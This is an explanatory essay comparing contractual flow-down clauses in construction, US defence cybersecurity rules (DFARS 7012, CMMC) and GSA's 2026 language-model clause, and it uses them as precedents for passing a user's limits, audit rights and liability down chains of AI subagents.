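# Flow-down clauses and sub-outsourcing rules as precedents for binding AI subagents

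## What a flow-down clause is, and why it bears on AI subagents

A flow-down clause is a contract term that a firm must repeat, in full or adapted, in its contracts with the firms it hires. Such clauses are common where work is subcontracted. Government departments put them in purchasing contracts, and building owners put them in construction contracts. Financial regulators impose similar rules on sub-outsourcing, in which a supplier to a bank or insurer passes part of the outsourced work to another supplier. In each field, the party at the top of the chain, the principal, depends on firms that it did not choose and may never deal with, but it still wants its terms to bind them. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human involvement, now pass parts of their tasks to other AI agents, and the people who use them face a similar problem.

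### One chain, from the owner to the glassmaker

A dispute over a building in Abu Dhabi shows how such a chain works. The owner, Sheikh Al-Oteiba, hired a firm called Simaan to build it. Simaan was the prime contractor, the firm that contracts directly with the principal (British lawyers say "main contractor"). Simaan hired an Italian firm, Feal, to supply and erect the curtain wall, the building's outer skin of glass and metal, and Feal bought the glass from the English manufacturer Pilkington. Each position in the chain is a tier, so Feal was a first-tier subcontractor. Pilkington was at the second tier, in the position of a sub-subcontractor, although it only sold goods and did no work on the site.

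In *Simaan General Contracting Company v Pilkington Glass Ltd (No. 2)* (1988), the main contract specified a particular green Pilkington glass that the Sheikh's architect wanted, and Simaan's subcontract with Feal required Feal to use only Pilkington's glass. The panels arrived in uneven shades of green and, in places, red. They worked technically, but green is the colour of peace in Islam, and the architect objected. The English Court of Appeal assumed these complaints were true in order to decide who could sue whom.

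The Sheikh had no contract with Pilkington, but he could act against Simaan, which stayed liable under the main contract for whatever it subcontracted. He withheld the price of the panels and could have taken Simaan to arbitration. Lord Justice Bingham expected the Sheikh to claim against Simaan, Simaan against Feal, and Feal against Pilkington. He conceded that this was cumbersome but thought it matched what the parties had agreed. Simaan instead bypassed Feal and sued Pilkington for negligence. The trial judge ruled in Simaan's favour, but the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling because Pilkington had never taken on a direct responsibility to Simaan, and such a responsibility would have fitted poorly with the chain of contracts the parties had chosen.

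A claim passed down a chain of contracts reaches the last party only if every claim along the way succeeds. If Feal had gone bankrupt, Simaan would still have been liable to the Sheikh, with little hope of recovering its loss from anyone.

### Privity, and why the owner needs its terms repeated

Under the rule of privity of contract, ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so a customer usually cannot sue a subcontractor for breaching the subcontract. New York courts apply the rule strictly. In *KTG Hospitality, LLC v Cobra Kitchen Ventilation, Inc* (2022), decided by the Appellate Division, Second Department, a restaurant owner complained that its new kitchen ventilation system was defective. The owner had paid its general contractor, which had paid the installer, and the owner had no contract with the installer. In the subcontract, the installer had promised to indemnify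 the owner, or protect it against liability arising from the installer's work, but the court still dismissed the contract claim. In New York, an outsider can enforce a contract if its wording clearly shows that the parties meant to allow this, or if nobody else could recover for the breach. The court found that the indemnity did not show that intention. It allowed the owner's separate claim for unjust enrichment against the installer to proceed.

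Privity does not stop people from suing a subcontractor whose carelessness injures them or damages their property, as the trade magazine Electrical Contractor points out. But when the work is merely poor, late or contrary to instructions, the owner can usually bring a contract claim only against the prime contractor. Privity also protects the owner, since under English law, according to Gould's *Subcontracts*, a subcontractor cannot sue the owner for the price of its work even if the prime contractor becomes insolvent.

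So the owner influences the lower tiers mainly through its contract with the prime contractor. The owner can require the prime contractor to put the owner's terms into each subcontract, and to have each subcontractor do the same one tier down. Under the American Institute of Architects' standard general conditions, reproduced by AIA Contract Documents (2022), the contractor must bind each subcontractor to the terms of the main contract, to the extent of that subcontractor's work, and must supply copies of the documents before the subcontractor signs. Each subcontract must preserve the owner's rights. "Where appropriate", the contractor must also require its subcontractors to make similar agreements with their own sub-subcontractors.

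However, the subcontractor makes its promise to the contractor, not to the owner. A flow-down clause of this kind creates a matching duty at every link in the chain, but does not by itself let the owner sue the firm at the bottom. The words "where appropriate" also let the contractor judge how far down the terms should go.

### Blanket and specific clauses

A blanket flow-down clause binds the subcontractor to the whole prime contract, often in a single sentence. A specific clause names the terms that pass down or sets them out in full.

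The blanket clause is quick to write but leaves much unclear. Suppose the prime contractor must notify the owner of any claim for extra money within 21 days, the period in the Institute's general conditions. A blanket clause gives the subcontractor 21 days as well. If the subcontractor uses all of them, its claim reaches the contractor on the day the contractor's own time runs out, a problem AIA Contract Documents warns about. The clause doesn't specify whether the subcontractor owed the contractor earlier notice so that the contractor could pass the claim on to the owner.

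Copying a main contract's terms word for word into a subcontract sometimes produces nonsense. Gould describes an English subcontract whose payment terms were to be "exactly the same" as those in the main contract, which let the owner hold back a sum, the retention, while the work was in progress. Applied literally, those terms would have made the retention larger than the subcontractor's entire price, so the Court of Appeal scaled it down in proportion.

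Courts also disagree about how much a blanket clause passes down. The law firm Bradley's *Incorporation Clauses* (2023) describes a 2023 decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit about a masonry subcontractor. The prime contract required insurance cover for the owner. The subcontract required cover only for the prime contractor, but it also contained a blanket clause. Applying Virginia law, the court held that the blanket clause did not oblige the subcontractor to insure the owner, because such a clause passes down only duties that concern the nature or scope of the subcontractor's work, and insuring the owner was not one of them.

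An Ohio appeals court reached the opposite result in 2013, as the law firm Taft's *Recent Ohio Court Ruling Supports Broad Interpretation of Construction Flow-Down Provisions* recounts. Subcontractors on an unfinished retirement community had liens, legal claims on the property as security for their unpaid bills. The prime contract's general conditions ranked those liens behind the construction lenders' mortgage. In one sentence, the subcontractors had agreed to be "bound by the terms of the Prime Contract and all documents incorporated therein" and to take on the contractor's duties with respect to their own work. They argued that the reference to their own work limited the whole sentence. The court read the sentence as two separate promises, the first of them unlimited, so the mortgage ranked ahead of the subcontractors' liens.

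The terms in doubt in such cases tend not to concern the physical work. New York courts also take the narrow view, and Mondaq reports a case there where a broad clause failed to bind a subcontractor to arbitration. Under the narrow view, a rule about materials or workmanship passes down easily, but a right to inspect the subcontractor's records might well not.

A clause that names the specific terms to pass down avoids most of this. *Incorporation by Reference*, a legal article on construction contracts, rates such clauses as much less ambiguous but much less common, because they take more work to draft. Any term the drafter forgets to name may not pass below the first tier, and a list that nobody tailors to the job fills up with irrelevant terms. Merle DeLancey, a lawyer, gave Construction Dive the example of a US federal clause about private security work abroad, which contractors must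 pass down even on building jobs inside the country.

### Limits, audit right and liability

Under either kind of clause, a principal is trying to get three things down the chain.

The principal's limits are its instructions about what the work must be and what nobody may do while doing it, such as which glass to use, which data to keep private and which suppliers to avoid. Its audit right lets it inspect records, premises or systems to check that the firms below it keep to those limits. Liability for breach determines who pays, and whom the principal can pursue, when someone breaks them.

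Limits, checks and liability can reach different distances down the chain. In the Abu Dhabi case the limit reached the bottom intact, since Pilkington knew exactly which glass the architect wanted. Checking was weaker, because the architect saw only a sample at the start and the panels once they were on the wall, and nobody noticed during manufacture that the coatings might have been applied wrongly. Each firm was liable only to the firm directly above it. A principal in that position has a rule that everyone knows about, but learns of the breach late and can make only the top firm pay.

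### Agents and subagents

An AI agent typically runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Given a goal, it makes a plan and acts on it with tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. It can also start or instruct other agents to do part of the job. The agent that divides the task is the orchestrator, and the agents it instructs are subagents. The orchestrator usually gives each subagent a written brief. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, an ordinary subagent starts without the conversation that led up to its task. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) therefore advises that every brief state the exact question, the files and tools the subagent may use, the form of the answer, and when to stop and report uncertainty. Subagents can start subagents of their own, up to three layers deep. If the orchestrator leaves one of the user's restrictions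 out of the brief, the subagent may never learn of it, much as a subcontractor may never see a term that the prime contractor failed to repeat.

Srinivasan (2026) describes a chain, much like subcontracting, in which one company's agent hands work to a second company's agent, which in turn calls on a third company's agent. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, already has a concept of the subagent. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that a human agent may normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, and must answer to the principal for what the subagent does. Kolt asks when an AI agent should have authority to appoint subagents, and whether those subagents should report only to the agent that created them or also to the human at the top. The latter is a question about audit rights. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*,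 Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw a similar parallel from management theory. They treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work, and warn that in a long chain each agent may pass along a subtly mistaken request without questioning it.

The most obvious difference between a subcontractor and an AI subagent is that the subagent is not a legal person and signs nothing. The American restatement of agency law, which Kolt cites, requires an agent to be a "person", meaning an individual, an organisation, a government or some other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. Software cannot do either, so an orchestrator and its subagent have no contract with each other for the subagent to breach. The subagent also has no money to pay damages and no reputation or business to lose in a lawsuit. A flow-down clause works on a subcontractor partly because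 the subcontractor can refuse to sign, and can suffer these losses if it signs and then breaches the clause.

How much this matters depends on who runs the agents. If one company operates the orchestrator and all its subagents, they resemble departments of a single firm more than a chain of contractors, and a user with a complaint has one party to pursue, which is simpler than the Sheikh's position. It is harder when the agents belong to several companies. The orchestrator may choose its subagents while the task is running, and Srinivasan points out that the business using it may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, add that current technical protocols can confirm that an agent exists and had permission to act, but cannot establish who is legally responsible for it. A California law in force since January 2026 stops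 a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan reads the law as leaving open which of three companies should pay when their agents fail together.

Some engineers want to build the missing commitments into the software. Under the rules proposed in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), an agent that delegates a task is liable for any breach by its subagent and must record the hand-over in its own audit trail. This is close to the position of a prime contractor. *RAILS* (2026) goes further by adding a new obligation at each hand-over, which both agents sign cryptographically. The signatures are good evidence of what one agent asked of another, but they are not consent in the sense that contract law requires. A principal seeking compensation would still have to find a person or company behind the key and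 show that the agent had authority to bind that person or company.

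## The US defence cybersecurity clause

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, buys weapons from prime contractors that subcontract much of the work. The subcontractors, some of them machine shops with a few dozen staff, receive drawings and test results along with the work. The department protects this information with a flow-down clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. DFARS, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, adds the department's own rules to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers purchasing across the US government. Unlike a blanket clause, the defence clause specifies what passes down, to whom, and which duties a subcontractor owes directly to the government.

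### What the clause protects

The clause applies when a firm handles "covered defense information". The current definition, in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), is unclassified information that law or government policy requires people to safeguard, such as engineering drawings with a military use. The information counts if the department marks it and supplies it for the contract, or if the contractor collects or develops it while doing the work. A firm designing a part for the army can therefore create protected information on its own computers without receiving a marked document. Contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts for the government, put the clause in every contract except those solely for off-the-shelf commercial goods.

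The firm must then secure each computer system that holds the information. The minimum standard is Special Publication 800-171, Revision 2, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 110 requirements cover matters such as two-step login, encryption and limits on who may open which files. A contractor that thinks a requirement does not apply, or that has an equally effective substitute, can ask the department's chief information officer to approve the departure. If the contractor stores the information with a cloud provider, it must make sure the provider meets a comparable government baseline and follows the clause's rules on cyber incidents.

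### Reports that skip the middle of the chain

A firm that discovers a cyber incident has 72 hours to report it to the department through a government website. It must identify which computers, accounts and data the intruder reached, and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the department wants them. On request, it must also give the department access to equipment for forensic analysis.

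A subcontractor at any tier reports in the same way, directly to the department. The department's system assigns the report a number, which each firm passes to the one above it until it reaches the prime contractor. The department gets the full report, but the prime contractor may learn only that an incident occurred. Firms in between cannot delay or soften the report, and the subcontractor need not describe its weaknesses to a customer that may also be a competitor. In a chain of AI agents, the equivalent would be a subagent that records a breach where the user can see it, without relying on the orchestrator to mention it.

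To make reporting safer for firms, the rules also bar officials from treating a report, by itself, as evidence that the firm had inadequate security. Officials must consult the department's cybersecurity staff and consider the firm's overall compliance. Even so, the system depends on the subcontractor noticing the intrusion and choosing to report it, and a firm with poor security is less likely to notice.

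### The paragraph that copies itself

Paragraph (m) of the clause requires the contractor to include the clause, "including this paragraph (m)", in its subcontracts. Each subcontractor must then do the same in its own subcontracts, so the clause can pass down through any number of tiers. Contractors must copy it "without alteration, except to identify the parties". Word-for-word copying works better here than it did with the English payment terms because the drafters wrote the clause for any tier, with wording such as "the prime Contractor (or next higher-tier subcontractor)".

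The clause passes only into subcontracts that involve covered defence information or provide "operationally critical support", meaning supplies or services that the department has designated as critical to military operations. The contractor decides whether the information a subcontractor needs is still covered, and consults the contracting officer if necessary. A prime contractor can therefore limit its suppliers' burden, for example by sending a machine shop only the few dimensions it needs instead of the full drawing.

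It also means that if a first-tier subcontractor wrongly decides that a drawing is not covered, none of the firms below it receive the clause. The department has no contract with any of them and may not know they hold the drawing. The mistake is easy to make because officials mark documents inconsistently, a problem that SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) lists among the industry's complaints.

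### Its number and place since February 2026

In 2026 the department rearranged these rules through class deviations, which are orders telling contracting officers to use new text in place of the published regulation. The law firm Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'* describes the changes, most of which took effect on 1 February. The policy behind the clause moved from DFARS subpart 204.73 to section 240.370, with only minor changes. The clause is still numbered 252.204-7012, although the "204" refers to the policy's former location.

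The department renumbered a related clause, which gives the government a right to inspect contractors' security, from 252.204-7020 to 252.240-7997. It deleted another, 252.204-7019, which had required bidders to hold a current security assessment, because the certification scheme described below now covers that requirement. Formal rulemaking, with public comment, will probably take a few years. Until then, contracts will use a mix of old and new numbers, so a prime contract and its subcontracts may cite different numbers for the same duty.

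### From self-declaration to certificates

For several years the department largely took contractors' word that they met the NIST standard. In 2019 its Inspector General reported that contractors were not consistently applying the required controls, including basic ones such as two-step login and strong passwords. Contracting offices also had no process for checking a firm's systems before awarding it a contract. From late 2020, the department required firms to score themselves against the standard and file their scores in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. Scores run from 110, for full compliance, down to minus 203.

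A contractor's self-awarded score could be very inaccurate. According to the Department of Justice, the defence contractor MORSECORP filed a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the true figure at minus 142. The company did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. It settled in March 2025 for $4.6 million.

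The department's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which it first announced in early 2020 and finalised in 2024. CMMC adds few security requirements for most firms. It mainly adds proof that they meet the existing ones, at three levels:

| Level | What the firm handles | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information that is not for public release | The firm itself, every year |
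| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, the government-wide category that includes most covered defence information | The firm itself or an approved private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information in the most sensitive programmes | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level a senior official of the firm must also affirm each year that the firm still complies.

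CMMC has its own flow-down clause, 252.204-7021. The earlier cybersecurity clause required a contractor to pass the duty down, which it could do by copying text into a subcontract. Under CMMC, before awarding a subcontract that involves protected information, the contractor must also ensure that the subcontractor holds a current certificate or status at the right level. Each subcontractor must do the same for its own subcontractors.

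The level a subcontractor needs depends on the information it will receive. A subcontractor that receives only basic contract information needs Level 1, even if the prime contractor needs Level 2. If the prime contractor needs an outside assessor's certificate and the subcontractor will handle controlled information, the subcontractor needs one too.

The department checks only the prime contractor, whose status the contracting officer looks up in the database before signing. Subcontractors do not send their system identifiers to the contracting officer, so the firm that hires them must check their status. Because firms can look up only their own records in the database, a prime contractor must ask its subcontractor for evidence and judge whether to believe it. A prime contractor with a deadline and only one available supplier has a reason to accept weak evidence.

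### The suspension of July 2026

The department planned to introduce the scheme in phases. Phase 1, which began in November 2025, relies mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, would have required contractors and subcontractors that handle controlled information to obtain a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) explains. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole scheme.

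In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, blamed prohibitive costs and red tape, especially for small businesses. Michael Duffey, the under secretary responsible for acquisition, called the rules a barrier that locked out start-ups and small manufacturers and would force others out of the market. Davies also acknowledged that there were too few assessors to do the work by November. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) had reported in May that there were about 100, while experts thought the scheme needed thousands.

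Certification can cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to a US Small Business Administration estimate cited by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Even a fraction of that could exceed the profit a small firm makes on defence work.

The cybersecurity clause, the NIST standard and the 72-hour reporting requirement remain in force. Officials may still ask bidders for a self-assessment at Level 1 or 2. They must remove the suspended requirements from open tenders, and from existing contracts by the next extension or scheduled amendment. Prime contractors must still check a subcontractor before award, but in most cases they will now be checking the subcontractor's self-assessment.

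The department received more than 1,100 responses during the review, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media. Respondents were self-selected, and many stood to save money. In September the department issued a third revision of its class deviation. The revision left the CMMC rules unchanged, according to *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028*, a blog post by Hive Systems, which sells mock assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems.

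Opponents of the pause argue that the old problem has come back. Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, wrote in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was no time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that a private, market-based scheme was "the converse of bureaucracy", but supported cutting costs and duplicated paperwork. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in certification, but some of the evidence for its case comes from contractors themselves. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that firms doubted their self-assessed scores even as those scores reached a record high. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reported similar findings from two surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath,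 security companies that sell to these contractors.

### The government's right to inspect and to refuse

The government can also check what firms report about themselves. The renumbered clause, 252.240-7997, requires a contractor to open its facilities, systems and staff to government assessors, and to put the same requirement in its subcontracts, except those for off-the-shelf goods. The assessors' score overrides any other assessment, and the firm has 14 business days to challenge their findings. The department can therefore assess lower-tier suppliers with which it has no contract, though it has far fewer assessors than suppliers.

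FAR 52.215-2, the standard audit clause for negotiated contracts, provides an older, more general right to financial audits. It lets the contracting officer examine a contractor's records and inspect its plant when the price depends on the contractor's costs. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, may also examine records and interview employees about transactions under the contract or a subcontract.

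The contractor must copy the clause into subcontracts above a threshold ($350,000 since October 2025) that have a cost-based price or require certified cost data or certain cost reports. Subcontractors must do the same with their own subcontracts. A small supplier with a competitively won fixed price usually falls outside the clause. This makes sense for an audit aimed at overcharging, because the government has little reason to study a supplier's costs when competition has set the price. The right to inspect security has to cover these suppliers too, because they can lose a drawing as easily as anyone else.

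Under FAR 52.244-2, a contractor whose purchasing system the government has not approved needs the contracting officer's written consent before it awards subcontracts priced on cost or by the hour, or large fixed-price ones. The contractor must identify the subcontractor, describe the work, state the price and explain how it chose the firm. A contractor with an approved system needs consent only for subcontracts that the contract singles out. In effect, approving a contractor's purchasing system takes the place of approving most of its subcontracts individually.

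Consent has two limits as a way to control a subcontracting chain. It applies to the prime contractor's own subcontracts, so it normally stops at the first tier. It also leaves the prime contractor fully responsible for the work, so the contractor cannot blame the government for approving a bad supplier.

For national security computer systems, the department can go further and refuse consent to a particular subcontractor, or order a contractor to exclude one, if senior officials find a significant risk that an adversary will sabotage or spy on the system through its suppliers. The officials must conclude in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. They can keep their reasons secret, in which case the excluded firm cannot challenge the decision in a bid protest.

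### Liability without a contract

Because of privity, the government generally cannot bring a contract claim against a subcontractor that ignores the cybersecurity clause. It can instead use the False Claims Act, which covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or knowingly causes someone else to submit one. A subcontractor doesn't bill the government, but the prime contractor's bill includes the price of the subcontractor's parts. If the subcontractor lied about those parts, it caused a false claim, even if the prime contractor didn't know about the lie.

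The Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *United States v. Bornstein* (1976). A subcontractor had supplied a radio manufacturer with electron tubes falsely marked as meeting a military standard. The manufacturer unknowingly put them into radio kits for the army and sent 35 invoices. The Court held the subcontractor liable for three penalties rather than 35, one for each shipment of mislabelled tubes, because the shipments were its own wrongful acts.

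Today a defendant can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a firm cannot escape liability by avoiding the facts. A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. This matters in a long supply chain because an employee of a third-tier supplier may see things that no government inspector would.

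A December 2025 settlement is an example of the Act being applied to the cybersecurity clause. Swiss Automation, an Illinois company that machines precision parts, supplied the department's prime contractors. The Department of Justice alleged that it had failed to adequately protect technical drawings for those parts. The company paid $421,234, of which $65,291 went to the former quality control manager who had brought the case. No court found the allegations true, but the government recovered money from a supplier with which it had no contract, over a duty passed down through the prime contractors' contracts.

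The Act punishes deception, so it does not replace an ordinary contract claim. A subcontractor that admits it has not met the standard may have breached its subcontract without deceiving anyone. Self-assessments bring more conduct within the Act's reach, because every score and yearly affirmation is a statement that may turn out to be false. This helps explain why the law firm Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) warned that the risk of enforcement would continue during the pause.

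### Too many clauses

Critics of flow-down make the opposite complaint, that the government passes down so many rules that good suppliers stay away. In 2018 the Section 809 Panel, which Congress had set up to simplify defence purchasing, counted 165 government-specific clauses that could apply to purchases of commercial goods, compared with 57 in 1995. The government keeps adding clauses on new subjects, including one on language models in 2026. A firm that sells mostly to private customers has to read each clause, keep records for it and perhaps risk a lawsuit, all for a small part of its sales.

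Prime contractors also pass down clauses they don't have to. For commercial subcontracts, FAR 52.244-6 lists the clauses they must pass down and allows only "a minimal number" of others. But a contractor that omits a required clause risks breaching its own contract, while the supplier bears most of the cost of an unnecessary one, so passing everything down is safer for the contractor.

It is harder to tell how many suppliers the clauses have driven away. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, found that the number of small businesses winning defence contracts fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020, even as the department spent more with them. The drop is consistent with the clauses driving suppliers away, but the department was also combining purchases into fewer, larger contracts during those years, and the figure counts only prime contracts.

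President Trump sided with the critics in Executive Order 14275 of April 2025, which directed that the FAR should contain only provisions that statute requires or that are essential to sound purchasing. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, agencies adopted rewritten text through class deviations first, with formal rulemaking to follow, and provisions that no statute requires will expire after four years unless the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, renews them.

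The overhaul shortened both the list of clauses that must pass to commercial suppliers and the checklist that contracting officers use when deciding whether to consent to a subcontract. One of the thirteen questions on the old checklist was whether the contractor had adequately translated the prime contract's technical requirements into the subcontract, which came close to checking whether the government's limits still applied to the subcontractor.

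Some of the trimming only rearranges the rules. The rewritten Part 4 merges six registration clauses into two, which shortens the text more than it reduces the work of complying. Miles & Stockbridge notes that the basic cybersecurity clause for all federal contractors has a new number but the same 15 safeguards. Clauses that Congress requires, such as the ban on certain Chinese metals in weapons, stay until Congress changes the law.

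Defenders of the clauses reply that protection is weakest in the lower tiers. In 2016 intruders took about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it on the F-35 fighter, from an Australian engineering firm with about 50 employees, one of whom looked after all its computers. Some of its internet-facing services still used default passwords such as "admin". A cheaper rule that stopped at the first tier would have missed such a firm, while the full set of 110 requirements might have driven it out of defence work.

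## The US government's 2026 clause for language models

In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government can buy from, had to decide which companies to bind when the product is a large language model. An official who types a question into a chatbot may depend on a reseller that holds the contract, a software firm that built the application, a cloud company that runs it and a laboratory that trained the model. GSA wanted its limits on the use of government data to bind the firms that could break them, and it took three attempts to decide which firms those were.

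The result is clause 552.239-7001 of the GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR), the agency's supplement to the FAR. GSA published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the final text in late September as a class deviation, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), an article on the trade news site FedScoop, reported that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

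### March: the prime contractor answers for everyone

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), bound firms according to their position in the supply chain. It used the term "Service Provider" for any entity that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system" without being a party to the contract. The prime contractor was responsible for a service provider's adherence to the clause, whether or not the provider was a subcontractor.

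The draft clause required firms to keep government data separate from other customers' data, log and justify each time a person looked at it, and delete it when the contract ended. They could not use it to train or improve models. They had 72 hours to report a security incident, and the contractor had to give 30 days' notice before adding a service provider. The draft also banned foreign AI systems, including any component that a non-US entity had made or controlled.

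Many of these duties fell on "the Contractor and Service Provider" together, though only the contractor had signed, and the draft did not require the contractor to copy the clause into its subcontracts. A reseller would have had to persuade each firm behind the product to accept the government's terms, and would have been responsible for the breach if a firm refused and then broke them. The draft also barred the AI system from refusing requests because of the provider's own discretionary policies, so such a refusal could have put a reseller in breach of its contract.

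*Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, by the law firm Ward & Berry, objected that the draft reached firms with no direct contract with the government. It also pointed out that prime contractors typically cannot see or control an AI provider's training data, model architecture or development process, which would make independent checks impractical.

### June: four roles, each with its own clause

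GSA extended the comment period, then published a substantially rewritten draft on 17 June. The new version applied only when a language model processed government data, which broadly meant what officials put into the model and the answers they got back. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and models incidental to the purchase.

GSA also dropped the catch-all service provider and defined four roles, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) sets out:

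- An LLM Developer designs, trains or makes available the underlying model.
- An LLM System Operator hosts and runs the model on cloud infrastructure.
- An LLM System Integrator selects, configures and adapts the model for a particular use, for example by writing its standing instructions.
- An LLM Service Provider delivers the finished application to government users.

Each role had its own flow-down clause, numbered 552.239-7001-1 to -4, with duties to match. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), only firms in specified roles such as these could receive government data, and only if the contractor had passed the relevant terms down to them.

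This fixed a defect of the March draft, which gave a company that only trains models the same duties as one that stores an agency's documents. But the contractor now had to sort its suppliers into roles. If a large AI company trained a model, hosted it and sold the finished application, the contractor would have to work out which of the clauses applied to that company. GSA seems to have expected difficulty, because its request for comments included the question "Do you understand how to implement the flow-down clauses?"

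The June draft addressed several other objections to the March version. GSA removed the ban on refusals and replaced the ban on foreign components with a duty to "maximize" the use of models under US control. But it tightened the rule on political neutrality. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The March draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to comply, while the June draft required them to ensure compliance. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) observed in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that a contractor could no longer excuse a breach by pointing to its supplier's commercial practices. They added that some of these suppliers might have no direct contractual relationship with the government and might not even know that they were supporting a federal contract.

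### Objections that pulled in opposite directions

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) described two complaints about who should carry the duties, both from companies that the draft would have burdened.

Nvidia, a chipmaker that also publishes open models, argued that the June draft would shut open models out of government contracts because their publishers could not meet its duties. The draft made the publisher of an open model an LLM Developer, with duties to accept, because it had "made available" the model. But anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines, so its publisher may never deal with the government or see any of its data. The contractors' association PSC (2026) also called the flow-down obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models,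 whose trained parameters are public.

Palantir, whose software platform lets customers use other companies' models, called it "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" that a platform should be responsible for models it does not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to the government, argued that contractors could not guarantee a model's neutrality, stop a commercial provider's staff from reviewing content, or force the provider to disclose a model's intermediate steps.

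The software industry group BSA wanted GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers, and to cover service providers only if they built and ran custom systems for the government. This is nearly the opposite of Nvidia's position. All of these companies had an interest in moving the duties to someone else, but they are right that a flow-down clause achieves little if it binds a firm that cannot do what the clause requires.

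Nvidia also offered a solution: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

### The final text: duties follow the data

GSA adopted something close to that rule. It deleted the four roles and wrote a new definition of "subcontractor". According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a subcontractor is any supplier, distributor, vendor or firm that meets two tests. It must provide goods or services for the contract, either to the prime contractor or to one of the other subcontractors, and it must process, transmit or handle government data. Because a subcontractor's own suppliers can qualify, the definition extends to every tier.

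The contractor must pass the clause to a subcontractor that meets the definition only if the subcontractor designs, develops, deploys, or operates and monitors AI, and that work relates to a model processing government data as part of what the government is buying. A printing firm that receives a model's answers handles government data but does no AI work, so the contractor need not pass the clause to it.

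The clause covers purchases of language models, chatbots, "agentic systems" and similar products in which the model is a material feature. It now expressly includes document and productivity tools with built-in language models, although the June draft exempted word processors. It does not apply to tools that a contractor uses only internally, which resolves a concern that Pullin and colleagues raised about consultants who use a commercial model to prepare reports.

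Government data is also easier to recognise than covered defence information, because an agency's prompts and the answers generally qualify without anyone marking them. Records left over from using the system are harder to classify. For these, GSA added a definition of "Government Usage Context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. A log showing that one office had suddenly started asking about a particular port might qualify, even if no single question was sensitive. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had proposed a very similar test at GSA's listening session in July.

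### What the contractor owes, and what it risks

The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use "best efforts" to conduct due diligence when it selects and oversees subcontractors. This may turn out to be weaker than the June draft, which required due diligence without the "best efforts" wording, though Will presents it as stricter. A contractor that presses a large AI company for details and gets no answer has arguably used its best efforts, but it has not learned much about the supplier.

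The contractor shows that it has complied through flow-down clauses in its subcontracts, due diligence records, and attestations, which are subcontractors' own statements that they comply. An attestation costs much less than an inspection but has the same weakness as the defence suppliers' self-awarded scores.

If someone materially violates the clause, the contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours. The defence clause requires a subcontractor to report an intrusion directly to the government. Under this clause the contractor gives the notice, so reporting a violation two tiers down depends on the contractor hearing about it first.

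The government does have one check that does not depend on the chain. It may run automated tests on the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and may suspend use of the model at any time. Neither power requires a contract with the model's developer or access to its premises. The tests can find faults that appear in the model's answers, but they will not reveal whether a cloud host has kept copies of the prompts.

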